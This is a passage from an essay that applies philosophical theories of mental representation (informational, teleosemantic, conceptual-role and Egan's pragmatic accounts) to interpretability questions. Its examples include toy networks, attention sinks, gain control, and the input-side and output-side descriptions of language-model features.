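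Shea suggests holding the processing fixed and asking which correlation, if it were stronger, would most improve performance. The classifier would do better if the unit matched dogs perfectly, but might do worse if it matched grass perfectly, since it would then miss the few dogs photographed indoors. This test supports "dog", although Shea treats it only as evidence. Egan would let the choice depend on what is being explained. "Grass" better explains how the unit works, and "dog" better explains how the classifier usually succeeds.

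This matters for anyone who labels components by what activates them. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes an activation vector for horses that sometimes responds to cows at night. A researcher might conclude that the vector represents several things, when in fact it represents horses and is sometimes wrong. To tell the difference, the dialogue proposes asking what training optimised the vector to do. A commenter replies that the response is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, such as confidently expecting to see a horse when somebody turns on a flashlight. This defines error by the vector's effects, without appealing to its training history, but it assumes that we already know what the later prediction is about.

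Theories based on history imply that two identical networks can differ in what they represent. If random numbers happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained classifier, the new network would give the same answers and respond identically to every ablation. On Millikan's theory, its units would have no proper functions and so no contents. On Shea's theory, they would also have no contents at first, but could acquire them after a fairly short history. In one of Shea's examples, a device assembled by chance moves along a line to a power source. Reaching the source counts as a success only once earlier visits have recharged the device and kept it going. An ordinary copy of a trained network differs from a chance duplicate because its weights result from the original's training.

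### The same signal, added or subtracted

The greenhouse and chamber examples cast doubt on the argument's conclusion. The toy network with y = 2h₁ − h₂ tests the converse, because its two units respond identically but have opposite effects on y. An informational theory gives the two units the same content, while a conceptual role theory that counts all of a unit's effects gives them different contents.

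On one reading of Millikan's theory, which emphasises how a representation is used, both units represent the value of x when x is positive, even though the network uses that information in opposite ways. When x is 3, y should be 3, and this requires both h₁ and h₂ to be 3. If h₂ were only 2, the output would be 4. The output unit subtracts h₂, but the correct output depends on h₂ matching x just as much as it depends on h₁ doing so.

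Yetman makes the same point with a map of Toronto. Someone who lines up the map's compass rose with a real compass will find the way, while someone who lines it up backwards will reliably get lost, but both are using a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore sets four conditions for a component to represent a feature: the component carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, whether or not that behaviour succeeds, and the component is part of the mechanism behind the behaviour.

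Results from GPT-2 small are another reason not to tie content to the direction of a component's effect. One attention head normally lowers the score of the correct name, but raises it when other heads are ablated. If the head's content depended on the sign of its contribution, ablating the other heads would change what this head represents, even if it still responded to the same words. It is simpler to say that the content stayed the same while its use changed.

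The two toy units could still differ in another kind of content. Philosophers distinguish *descriptive* representations, which are supposed to match the world, from *directive* ones, which are supposed to bring something about. An order, for example, is directive, and it isn't false if nobody obeys it. We could say that h₁ carries the instruction "raise y" and h₂ "lower y", while both describe x the same way. Shea's theory allows for directive contents, which come from correlations with outputs, but requires some descriptive content elsewhere in the system. Egan would presumably use whichever description made the calculation easier to follow.

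### Jobs without an obvious subject

Some components have a specialised job that doesn't seem to be about anything, such as *gain control*, which keeps signals within a usable range. Suppose two units respond to the brightness of two patches in an image, with activations of 4 and 2 in dim light and 40 and 20 in bright light. A third unit, g, adds the two activations, and the next layer divides each of them by g. This gives 0.67 and 0.33 in both kinds of light, so later layers can compare the patches without being affected by the lighting.

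The component g scales everything and favours no answer in particular. It carries information about the total brightness, and the division gives the right proportions only if g matches that total. It meets the requirements of the informational theories and of Millikan's theory, so it plausibly represents the light level. This is easier to see from what g responds to than from its effect on the output.

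An *attention sink* is a harder case. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token of the text, which adds almost nothing to their output. If the state that draws attention to this token is the same for every text, it carries no information about the text, so it would not represent anything under an informational theory or Yetman's conditions. It would not do so under Shea's theory either, because there is no correlation for the network to exploit. The state still has a specific causal role, and ablating it could greatly reduce the network's performance.

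Conceptual role theories need a way to exclude such cases. Block restricts conceptual roles to part of a state's causes and effects. Happy thoughts might strengthen the immune system, for example, but that effect isn't part of what they mean. We know roughly which connections matter for thoughts, since inferences count and immune responses don't, but we have no such division for a neural network. If every effect counts, then every component that affects the output represents something. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, calls that "an utterly vacuous outlook". Egan's account avoids this problem because a state counts as a representation only when a theory assigns it a content, and a researcher can fully explain an attention sink without assigning it one.

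Although the sink itself represents nothing, the amount of attention a head pays to it could represent something, because that amount can vary with the text. For example, if an induction head attends to the first token whenever it finds no earlier copy of the current word, this attention carries the information that there is no match. If later processing also relies on that information, the attention could represent the absence of a match.

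Which connections count also matters for comparing a network before and after further training. If a component's content depends on all its connections, any change to the weights may slightly alter what every component represents. Block suggests either counting only some connections as relevant to meaning or accepting similar meanings instead of requiring identical ones. For networks, similarity seems more practical, because nobody has a principled way to select the connections.

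### Content without a specialised neuron

In the layer where n₁ = a − b and n₂ = a + b, the directions of a and b were specialised but the neurons were not. None of the main positions requires a representation to be a neuron. A direction can carry information, play a role in a calculation or acquire a function through training, and Egan explicitly allows patterns of activation across hidden units to have content. The layer can therefore represent a and b without a specialised neuron for either.

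A direction doesn't have to be specialised to have content either. If tasks A and B both depended on information about *a*, removing the direction that represents *a* would harm both tasks, so the direction would be important rather than specialised. It would still represent *a* just as well. A language model's representation of which language a text is in might be like this, since nearly every task could depend on it.

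Geiger and colleagues go further and consider a content that no state of the network seems to hold. Their circuit compares two pairs of pictures. One variable, d₁, records whether the first pair matches. A second, d₂, computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, and the output copies d₂. The output doesn't depend on d₁, so to make the circuit treat the first pair as different, the experimenter has to change d₁ and also replace the rule for d₂ with one that uses only the second pair.

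Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a sense, this circuit represents whether the first pair matches, but suggest that we must then identify the representation with an operation on the circuit instead of a set of its states. On an informational theory, the content would be in d₁, where the circuit never uses it. On a theory based on history, there would be no reason to attribute the content to d₂ unless training had produced d₂'s rule through a step that compared the first pair. A simpler worry is that replacing the rule for d₂ produces a different circuit, so the result is weaker evidence about what the original circuit represented than the result of changing one of its activations would be.

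### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

Researchers describe the features of a language model in two ways. An input-side description, such as "fires on medical terms", summarises the texts that activate the feature. An output-side description, such as "promotes the word 'hair'", summarises the words that become more likely when the feature is stronger. In Arad and colleagues' 2025 study, few features scored highly on both sides. For example, one feature scored highly for responding to "primary", and a different one for promoting "hair".

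An output-side description adds information that no list of activating texts contains. It helps researchers choose features for steering a model, and it would distinguish h₁ from h₂. In Melander and colleagues' 2026 study of a vision transformer, some channels seemed to carry information about a class while working against that class. An input-side label would have named the class correctly but given the wrong impression of the channels' effect.

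Output-side descriptions can also miss content. The "primary" feature plausibly represents a word that has already occurred, even though its output score was close to zero. What the model should write next depends on the rest of the sentence.

A component can promote an output without representing it. For example, a constant bias that makes "the" more likely after every text carries no information about any text. Even a component that does carry information may represent something other than the output it promotes. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a network that learns to sort objects into categories. Each of its hidden units responds to a particular object and helps to activate the right category. Shea's test doesn't determine whether such a unit represents the object or the category. Shea chooses the object because this makes it clearer how the network gets from an object's appearance to its category.

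A feature that promotes "hair" could have either of two contents connected with its output. It might be a forecast, "the next word is 'hair'", or an instruction, "choose 'hair'". These have different conditions for getting things right:

| Next word in the text | Word the model chooses | Forecast | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| hair | hair | true | carried out |
| hair | eyes | true | not carried out |
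| eyes | hair | false | carried out |
| eyes | eyes | false | not carried out |

Strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to choose "hair" on either reading, so steering experiments can't decide between them.

Some signals may both describe a situation and direct a response. *Teleosemantics* describes monkeys that run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Papineau thinks the response determines what each alarm describes, since running into the trees helps only if there is a leopard. But we could also interpret the leopard alarm as an instruction to run into the trees. Millikan calls representations that are both descriptive and directive "pushmi-pullyu" representations.

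For the "hair" feature, a theory based on history can appeal to how the model learned. In pre-training, the model predicts existing text, and training corrects it using the word that came next. The feature's outgoing weights therefore developed because its activity went with "hair" in the text, which supports reading the feature as a forecast. Developers may later train the model by rewarding its own answers. There is then no existing text for a forecast to match, so the feature is better read as an instruction. The feature could change from a forecast to an instruction while its activations and outgoing weights stayed almost the same.
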